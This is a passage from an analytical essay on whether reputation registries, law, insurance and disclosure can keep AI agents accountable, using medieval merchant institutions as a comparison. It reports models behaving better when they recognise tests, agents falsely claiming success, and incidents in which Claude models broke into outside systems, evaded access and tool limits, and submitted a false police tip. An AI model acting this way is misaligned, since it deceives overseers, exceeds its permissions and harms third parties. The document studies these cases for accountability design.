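Models are getting better at recognizing tests. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance, though not as well as people. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later results from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The share of tests that the model mentioned unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions.

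Recognising a test does not always change a model's conduct. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because its actions in a simulation seem to have no consequences. In practice, models often behave more safely when their output mentions that they are being tested. A record based on recognisable test jobs is therefore likely to make an agent look somewhat better than it is.

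Researchers can look for the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model did so about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the figures for Claude show how large the gap between recognising and mentioning can be.

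None of this evidence concerns customers' ratings directly, although Advani's customer-service agents falsely claimed success less often on tasks whose results customers could check.

Ratings from ordinary customers have one advantage over tests, which is that the agent usually finishes the job before anyone decides whether to rate it. The donation game gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose a recipient reports a refusal only with probability p, and the donor cannot tell in advance whether it will. The donor then does best to give if:

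p ≥ c(1 − γ²) / [γ(b − γc)]

With a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a γ of 0.99, recipients need to report only about one refusal in 200. With a γ of 0.5, they need to report one in three. These figures are low because a single report ends all future gifts, a much harsher punishment than one bad rating in a real registry. But if the donor could tell which recipients would stay silent, it would refuse them every time, however reliably the others reported.

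A registry should therefore avoid revealing to agents which jobs customers can rate. The signed permissions in the earlier revision of ERC-8004 would have revealed this.

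## Which differences between traders and AI agents weaken the comparison?

When an agent in Palermo cheated Nissim, the other merchants could protect themselves by hiring somebody else. Replacing an AI agent may not protect a client in the same way, because the new agent may be another copy of the same model.

### Copies fail together

Suppose a model gets 2% of bookings wrong because it misreads one kind of fare rule. A client who tries ten bookings has an 82% chance of seeing no mistake. If 1,000 clients each make ten bookings and pool their records, they will find about 200 mistakes. Each mistake is evidence about every copy of the model, whereas one trader's conduct told merchants little about another's. Pooled records should therefore be more useful for choosing AI agents than they were for choosing traders.

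Acting on the evidence is harder. The customer with the wrong ticket to Lisbon gains nothing by moving to a rival travel company whose agent runs on the same model. Asking a second agent to check the ticket has the same weakness. If two agents each get 2% of bookings wrong, both will be wrong on about four in 10,000 bookings when their errors are independent, but on about 200 when they share the same fault.

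Using a model from another developer helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

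*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models can look more alike than they are because they all tend to fail on hard questions. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only the questions that both models got wrong, though models may still agree because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. The reason two agents fail on the same booking makes little difference to a client.

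Shared mistakes can also corrupt the ratings. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. A registry that lets a model write the ratings, as Cairn does, could therefore record a shared mistake as good work.

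A developer can correct every copy of an agent with one update, whereas exposing one dishonest trader did not improve the others. Clients can also look for models that make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person. To choose such models deliberately, a client would need to know which mistakes each one makes as well as how many.

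### The cost of leaving a developer

In Greif's model, merchants cannot credibly threaten to shun a cheat when every honest agent is busy. A rival AI model usually has the capacity to serve another client, but it may not be good enough to replace the model being shunned.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. An earlier survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, counts companies instead of dollars and reports that 33% of 162 enterprises built their agents mainly on OpenAI's platform, 24% on Google's and 11% on Anthropic's. The surveys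 differ on who leads, but in all of them a few companies have most of the market.

Suppose a client gets $10,000 worth of work a month from the strongest model and pays $2,000 for it. The next-best model would do $7,000 worth of work for $1,000. Switching would reduce the client's gain from $8,000 to $6,000. If the developer spends $800 a month on serving this client, it would lose $1,200. The boycott would cost the client more than it cost the developer, and a client who had suffered no harm would have no reason to join. But if the next-best model improved until it did $9,000 worth of work for the same price, switching would cost the client nothing.

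The threat is therefore more credible when rivals are close. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic", but finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Each typically held that position for only a few months. Clients can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that these models handled 78% of the text processed in one week of November 2026 by a service that sells access to dozens of developers' models. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, so many clients evidently think the strongest models are worth paying for.

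Many companies don't change models, even though services like OpenRouter make it technically easy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one. New models also take few users from rival developers, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*. The OECD says security concerns could make switching more expensive as companies connect agents more deeply to their systems.

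A large client can take months to leave an AI provider. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department planned to remove the models by the end of August but stopped using them only in October, because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. A senior official and Palantir's technology chief have both commented on the change, and both had reasons to make it sound easy. The official says in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that users liked the replacements and that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The technology chief, whose company's military platform had used Claude, said that the change had not hampered operations, as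 Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

Other clients did not follow in large numbers. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending rose from 40% to 55% over the year. The dispute was about the terms of use rather than bad work, so other clients had little reason to join in. It is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to leave a developer than of whether clients would shun one that had cheated another client.

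Clients can also punish a developer by moving only some of their work elsewhere. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports payments by American businesses that use the finance company Ramp. In October, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid at least one AI supplier. At least 28.6% therefore paid both developers and could move some work from one to the other without finding a new supplier.

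Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses provided 80% of the revenue that went to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a few of these large clients acted together, they could hurt a developer badly, and they are probably few enough to hear one another's news, as the Maghribi traders did. But they may also have the most to lose by giving up the strongest models. Shunning an operator is usually much easier, since another company can offer a similar agent built on the same model.

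### Agents without goods of their own

Most Maghribi agents were also merchants, so other traders could punish a cheat by withholding money they owed him. An AI agent owns nothing unless somebody funds it, and it pays any other agents it hires with somebody else's money. Its clients therefore can't punish it by withholding its own capital.

The traders' double role also gave them a reason to share news, since a man who served as an agent one season might need an honest agent the next. The clients of a booking agent don't work for one another, so a client who spends half an hour documenting a mistake mostly helps strangers, some of whom may be competitors. A registry has to give clients another reason to report.

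Genoa may be a closer parallel, because far fewer of its trading families acted as both merchants and agents. *The Maghribi traders* describes how family firms in thirteenth-century Italy pooled their capital and hired agents from outside the family, both on a permanent basis, with the agents employed exclusively. An agent who expected a long career with one firm had more to lose if it dismissed him. Maghribi families usually kept their accounts separate, although they knew of contracts for pooling capital. Greif argues that the Maghribis had less to gain from long employment, because a cheat could already expect other merchants to shun him.

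Suppose that in the earlier example with 100 merchants and 120 agents, outside events end only 2% of posts each season instead of 20%. If merchants ignore an agent's past when they hire, the lowest wage that keeps him honest falls from 6.40 dinars to about 1.98, which a merchant can afford. If they all shun cheats, that wage falls only from 1.16 dinars to about 1.09.

A client might therefore get some of the protection of a shared reputation by offering an operator a long contract that ends if the operator cheats. But a long contract also makes it harder for the client to switch to a better agent.

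An AI agent's lack of property matters less if the operator has something to lose. For example, a travel company's clients can withhold its fees for bad work or ask it for a deposit in advance. But if the developer's model caused the mistake, the operator may lose its deposit without being able to fix the fault.

### Satisfied clients and injured strangers

The merchants' reputation system protected merchants. If an agent in Palermo had sold spoiled pepper as fresh, the pepper's owner might have been pleased with the price, and the buyer's complaint would have mattered only if other merchants cared about it.

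Client ratings have the same bias. Suppose a booking agent reserves refundable seats on five flights, waits for the prices to change and cancels four of them at the last minute. The client saves $80, the airlines lose $400 on seats they can no longer sell, and the agent gets a perfect rating. If other clients choose agents by rating, the practice will spread.

The people harmed may never have chosen to deal with the agent. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used AI models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that shared models can benefit applicants on average, because those with offers have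 more firms to choose from. But a good applicant whom every model underrates is not a client, and all 20 firms could still be satisfied with their agents.

The same developer may also supply both sides of a deal. This would happen in about 41% of deals if buyers and sellers chose developers independently, in proportion to the spending shares that Menlo Ventures estimates. Suppose a model tends to accept the seller's first offer. Sellers who use it might rate it 90 and buyers 30. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 60, which matches neither group's experience. Separate scores for buying and selling would show that it serves sellers much better than buyers.

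A registry could also let injured outsiders report. ERC-8004 already accepts feedback from almost anybody, so an airline could complain about the cancelled seats. A customer might not care, or might even prefer an agent that gets her a bargain at an airline's expense, but she would care if airlines refused the agent's bookings. Reputation can therefore protect outsiders whose cooperation the agent needs. It does much less for a rejected job applicant, who has no cooperation to withhold and may need legal protection.

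### Complaints that clients cannot publish

If an agent overlooks an important clause while reviewing a merger contract, the client could prove the mistake by publishing the contract, but that would reveal the planned merger. Competitors might infer from even a vague complaint that the company was negotiating one. The Maghribi traders had secrets too, but they could choose whom to tell by letter, whereas anyone can read a public registry.

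If clients don't rate confidential work, an agent's record can make it look safer than it is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, of which 1% go wrong, and reviews 1,000 contracts, of which 6% go wrong. Clients rate half of the bookings but, because the contracts are confidential, only 20 of the contract reviews. If the rated jobs are typical of their kind, the recorded error rate will be about 1.2%, although the true rate is 3.5%.

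Technology can help a client prove an agent's failure without publishing the contract. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a computer chip that can hide the data a program uses and reveal only selected results. The client could use one to run a checking program on the contract. The chip would certify that this program had run on the hidden contract and found a clause the agent missed. The registry would publish only the agent's number, the kind of task and the result. Allen and colleagues point out that a blockchain does not provide this secrecy by itself.

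The certificate would not prove that the contract was genuine or that the checking program was right. A dishonest client could supply an altered contract, and a checker built on the same model as the agent might miss the same clause the agent missed. If only a few companies do a certain kind of work, even the date and type of task could identify the client. The method is still much better than asking the client to choose between publishing everything and saying nothing.

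### Harms too rare to leave a record

Some failures are so harmful that clients would want to know about them even if they happened once in 100,000 tasks. Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 independent tasks without a serious failure. If the chance of failure in each task is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

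p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

A record of 10,000 clean tasks is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record is too short to show it. If each failure did $100,000 of damage, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean an average loss of $30 per task, which could easily exceed the fee for a booking. The agent would need about 3 million clean tasks to bring the upper limit down to one in a million.

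This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but copies of an agent can all fail for the same reason on the same day. Suppose the copies make 1,000 bookings a day in total, and on average, on one day in 1,000, an airline changes its fare page in a way that makes them get every booking wrong. The chance of ten clean days, and so of 10,000 clean bookings, is 99%, even though the long-run failure rate is 1,000 per million, more than three times the supposed limit. The record contains only ten independent observations, one for each day, and ten clean days are compatible with failure on about a quarter of all days.

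The calculation also assumes that future tasks will be like past ones. If the operator changed the model after the first 7,000 tasks, only the last 3,000 tested the present agent, and the limit rises to about 1 in 1,000. If the agent starts booking trips through countries with complicated visa rules, its clean record on domestic flights is little help in estimating how often it will strand a passenger.

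A reputation system also depends on clients noticing failures and reporting them. If they report only one in ten, 10,000 tasks without a complaint are compatible with a failure rate of about 30 in 10,000.

Merchants had far less evidence than this about their agents. By the same calculation, a trader who had handled 20 cargoes honestly could still have had a 14% chance of cheating on each. But merchants relied mainly on what he stood to lose by cheating. And a trader could steal only the goods he held, whereas a faulty model can harm thousands of clients at once.

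Developers can partly make up for this by running millions of simulated tasks, which no merchant could have done with a human agent, although models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Near misses can also provide evidence sooner. Suppose the bank blocks 99 in 100 of an agent's attempts to pay the wrong account. If the agent made no such attempts in 10,000 independent tasks, the upper limit would be 3 in 10,000 for attempts and about 3 in a million for completed payments to the wrong account. But clients rarely see blocked attempts, so the operator or the bank would have to report them, and the limit for completed payments holds only as long as the bank keeps blocking 99 in 100 attempts.

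## What must law, insurance and disclosure add to reputation?

A long run of tasks completed without incident cannot rule out a rare disaster, and clients seldom see the near misses that might warn them of one. Somebody has to collect the evidence, decide what it proves and enforce payment for the damage. Greif and his critics agree that the Maghribi traders used courts for part of this work. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif suggests that the courts probably made boycotts less frequent by settling straightforward disputes over debts and accounts. This would have helped everyone, since merchants who boycott an agent lose his services.

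*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how a judge who only kept a record, and had no power to seize property, could make trade possible among strangers.

### A judge without police

Their model draws on the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from all over Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often exchanged promises to deliver goods later, and a cheat could leave before anyone noticed. In the model, no two traders meet twice, and nobody can see what happened in others' trades. Without a judge, everyone cheats, because a trader's conduct can't affect how his next partner treats him.

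With a judge, each trade has five steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, and each is either honest or cheats.
3. A victim can complain at his own expense, but only if he paid for the query in step 1.
4. The judge establishes the truth and orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him to pay, but the judge permanently records an unpaid judgment and reports it to anyone who asks.

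In this invented example of a dispute, an honest trade earns each side 10 pounds, while a cheat earns 30 and his victim loses 20. A query costs 1 pound and a complaint 5. A pound next season is worth 0.9 of a pound today. The victim receives only four-fifths of what the cheat gives up in damages, because the cheat may have to sell goods in a hurry.

Pietro asks about Hugh, hears of no unpaid judgments, and buys cloth from him. The cloth is worthless, so Pietro complains, and the judge awards him 24 pounds, which costs Hugh 30. If Hugh pays, he loses everything he gained by cheating. If he refuses, nobody will trade with him again, because a man with an unpaid judgment has no reputation left to protect and would cheat any new partner. His future trade is worth 81 pounds (9 × 0.9 / 0.1), more than the 30 he would lose by paying, so he pays. He can foresee this before he delivers the cloth,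 so he does better to be honest.

The general condition is:

δ(π − Q) / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[a − π, f(C)]

π is the profit from an honest trade, a is the gain from cheating, Q is the fee for a query, C is the cost of a complaint, J is the damages, f(J) is what the damages cost the cheat, and δ is today's value of a pound received next season. In the example, the damages have to cost Hugh between 20 and 81 pounds. He can profit by cheating and then paying if they cost him less, but if they cost more he will refuse to pay, and Pietro, foreseeing this, won't complain. If a pound next season is worth less than about 0.69 today, no award will work.

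The rule in step 3 gives traders a selfish reason to consult the record. A trader who skips the query cannot complain, and his partner, who knows this, will cheat him. Victims complain because they expect compensation, which also warns everyone else. The ERC-8004 registries offer clients neither incentive, since a customer gets no compensation for reporting a bad booking and loses no rights by ignoring the ratings.

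The model relies on a judge who always finds the truth. Milgrom and colleagues also consider one case in which he is dishonest and threatens to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader unless the trader bribes him. A trader who expects endless demands will refuse and stay away for a season, which costs the judge his fee and makes the threat unprofitable. They found it harder to stop a judge from taking a cheat's bribe to conceal a real judgment. A registry funded by operators' fees would face the same temptation.

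The model also has only one trading centre, so it doesn't cover the possibility that a merchant cheats at a small fair and returns to Champagne with his rights intact. An operator could similarly cheat customers in one registry and keep a clean record in another.

The account is disputed as history. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the organisers controlled entry and jailed merchants they caught cheating, powers the judge in their model lacks. They think states later took over enforcement mainly because state enforcement was cheaper. If a court can seize a cheat's property, traders no longer need to pay to check one another's records.

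### A ruling on the Lisbon ticket

A similar system could work for the customer who asked for a refundable ticket to Lisbon. Before booking, her software would pay a few cents to check that the travel company had no unpaid rulings against it. The check would also entitle her to complain later.

Suppose an AI agent tells a traveler that her $400 ticket is refundable, and she then has to cancel the trip. She sends an arbiter her instructions, the agent's report, and the airline's fare conditions. The company that runs the agent has to supply its log. If the company refuses, the arbiter can assume that the log would have supported her.

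The company then has two weeks to reply. It might show that she changed her instructions halfway through the conversation, or that the airline's own page described the fare wrongly. It might also admit the mistake and blame the model, in which case the arbiter would ask the developer to reply too. The ruling names the responsible party, the kind of mistake and the model version, and sets the sum owed. The company's reply appears next to the ruling.

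If nobody checks a reply, readers may not know whom to believe, as sometimes happened with the self-reports in Zhu and colleagues' donation game. An arbiter who has seen the log can say which parts of the reply are true.

Other customers' software will still deal with the company if it pays, but will turn it away if it doesn't. This works as a deterrent, but customers also want to choose a good agent. Unpaid rulings alone don't distinguish a company that gets one ticket in ten wrong and always pays from one that never makes a mistake. The record should therefore also include paid rulings and the number of bookings.

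Arbitration would be too expensive for most mistakes, since the agent payments that Ramji and colleagues studied averaged about nine cents. But if the same fault in one model version made 5,000 customers lose nine cents each, their losses would total $450, and one ruling could cover them all. An AI arbiter would be cheaper, but one built on the agent's own model might misread the fare rules in the same way.

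### Whom the law can reach

The arbiter can threaten a company only with the loss of future business. If a company causes $1 million of damage and expects to earn $100,000 from the registry's customers, it will do better to leave the registry than to pay. A court can still make the company pay, provided that the victim can find it and it has the money. Credentials that name an owner make the company easier to find.

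Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote a standard American legal definition of an agent as someone who acts under a principal's control and can change the principal's legal position towards other people. An AI agent's mistake may therefore bind its customer first. If the customer authorised the agent to buy her a ticket, the airline can usually hold her to the purchase. She can then claim against the travel company, which can try to recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault, although their contract may limit the amount.

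Sometimes the company that runs the software has made the promise itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Other companies accept responsibility without a ruling. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors, which is what one would hope for from someone who bears the loss and can correct the fault.

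Desai and Riedl doubt that lawmakers should try to control software with incentives and penalties, as they would a human agent. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for technical ways to prevent them. One way is through the API, the set of requests that a program can make to another company's systems. An airline's API could, for instance, require every agent to state whether its client wants a refundable fare, then reject a purchase that didn't match. The agent could also explain a purchase to the client before making it, so that she can stop it.

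These measures would have prevented the Lisbon mistake more reliably than a bad rating. The threat of liability gives the travel company a reason to build them, because the software's owners can respond to a penalty even if the software does not.

The law can also define misconduct that clients wouldn't notice. Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which Desai and Riedl find missing from current methods of training AI agents. An agent that steers customers towards fares with a higher commission breaches this duty even if they enjoy their trips and give it perfect ratings. Outsiders with no business to withhold, such as a job applicant whom every firm's model rejected unfairly, can also go to court if the law gives them a claim.

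Developers are harder to hold liable than operators, because the victim often has no contract with the developer. Revised EU rules on product liability, which apply to products released after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. But they cover only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone who merely paid for the wrong ticket.

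### When the operator can't pay

Liability does little to deter a company that has few assets. Suppose an operator owns $50,000, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. Checks costing $4,000 a year would prevent the damage, and they are well worth it because the expected damage is $10,000 a year. But the operator can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 a year, and it does better to skip the checks and risk bankruptcy.

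Compulsory insurance could change this. An insurer would have to charge the operator at least $10,000 a year if it skipped the checks, but could charge very little if it ran them. The operator would then save money by running the checks. A stake could have the same effect, but it would have to be close to $1 million, which the operator doesn't have.

The insurer has to know whether the operator makes the checks. If it can't tell, it has to charge careful and careless operators the same, and nobody gains by being careful. So an insurer has good reason to demand logs, test results and past rulings. It may also read them more critically than a customer would, because it loses money if it misjudges the operator. Operators might show an insurer records that they would never publish, and customers would learn something from the insurer's refusal to cover an agent, even without knowing the reason.

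Shared models make these policies dangerous to sell. An insurer that covers 1,000 such operators, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, can expect ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than one in 500, so reserves of $20 million would nearly always be enough. If all the operators use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Few insurers could survive that year, even though the average is still $10 million a year.

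This helps to explain why some insurers prefer to exclude the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general business liability policies. An operator can therefore have general liability insurance but no cover for its agent's mistakes. Specialist firms such as Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, have begun to sell separate cover for AI failures. A registry that lists insurance should record whether the policy covers the agent's mistakes, and up to what amount.

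### What developers already know

The largest records of what AI models do are held outside public registries. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of their work (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That is roughly 3,000 times the number of feedback records Xiong and colleagues found on three blockchains. The transcripts came from tests, training and internal logs rather than clients' jobs, but they can reveal faults that clients would later encounter.

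A company can hold records of an agent's misconduct without knowing it. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It found a fourth, from January, because METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had asked for transcripts. While gathering them in August, Anthropic noticed a set that it had overlooked, which contained the break-in. It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them without finding another case as serious. Claude was checking the work of models from its own family, so it could have missed a fault that it shared with them.

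A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, which the company considered much less serious. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools.

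In one incident, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the records of the website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

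No reputation registry would have caught this tip, because there was no client to leave a bad rating and the police didn't know that an AI model had sent it. Anthropic had the transcript and told the police 81 days after the event, a delay that includes the time it took both to notice the tip and to report it. If a false lead had got past the spam filter, it could have wasted detectives' time for eleven weeks.

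Disclosure did lead to changes. Fortune reports that Anthropic was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that it had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic itself decided how to respond to its mistakes and how much to publish about them. It left the affected organisations unnamed and limited the detail it gave, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

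Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's public account matches its private one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's internal report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

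These reviewers had limited independence. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, although it removed nothing. Anthropic did remove material from a later review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing, although they couldn't check the reasoning.

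### Duties to report

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, grave harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to correct a fault, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

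California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

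The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not have met either threshold, since a spam filter stopped it before it did any harm. Neither law requires a travel company to report a wrong ticket. Reporting near misses and small repeated mistakes remains largely voluntary, though these reports could build a useful track record.

The 15 days also begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that seldom searches its transcripts will find little to report. To prevent this, a law could require regular searches or let an outside auditor choose a random sample of transcripts.

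Even a prompt report may never reach other clients. California exempts the reports from public records requests and provides for anonymised summaries, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets. A regulator can act on a report of what happened to Nissim, but Ephraim still doesn't hear about it.

### The costs of compulsory disclosure

A law could require developers and large platforms to publish more about their agents' failures. Clients need to know which model version failed, at what kind of task, with what result, and whether somebody has fixed it. They don't need whole transcripts. Publishing those would expose other clients' contracts, medical questions and passwords, and removing names often isn't enough to hide a client's identity.

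OECD's *Claude AI Vulnerabilities Enable Silent Data Theft and Malicious Redirects* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes flaws that let attackers steal users' data from Anthropic's Claude.ai. It adds that the company had fixed the main flaw and was working on the rest. An AI model wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. If such a summary attributed a flaw to the wrong company, that company could lose customers before anyone corrected the mistake.

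A company that loses business to a false accusation can sue for defamation. American law generally protects a website from liability for what its users post, but not for what it writes itself. A registry might therefore prefer to publish raw complaints rather than its own findings, because complaints carry less legal risk, even though they are less reliable. Hearing the company first and publishing its reply should make errors rarer. The law could encourage this by protecting registries that follow a fair procedure and correct their mistakes promptly.

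Compulsory disclosure can also make careful developers look bad. Suppose one developer's models cause 200 incidents and the developer finds half of them, while a second developer's models cause 400 and that developer finds 5%. The first reports 100 incidents and the second reports 20, so customers who compare the totals will choose the worse developer. Each report should therefore state how much work the models did and how much of that work the developer searched for incidents, and an auditor should check both figures.

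Large developers can bear these duties more easily than small ones. If searching transcripts costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The EU and California avoid much of this problem by regulating only the most advanced models, but this leaves out most operators.

Secrecy helps established firms too. A marketplace that holds an operator's ratings makes it hard for the operator to leave, because it would have to start again elsewhere without a record. The law could give operators the right to take a signed copy of their ratings with them, provided it included the bad ones. A developer with millions of transcripts also learns about faults that a newcomer must discover for itself. Forcing the developer to share all this evidence would weaken its incentive to collect it and might help rivals build more powerful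 models, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions.

It therefore seems better to show the full evidence to a regulator or auditor and publish a short entry for everyone else. For the false tip, the entry would name the model, describe the task and the form it submitted, and say what Anthropic had changed. It would also give the dates when Claude sent the tip, Anthropic noticed it and the police heard about it, so that clients could see how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip and how many it then spent without disclosing it.
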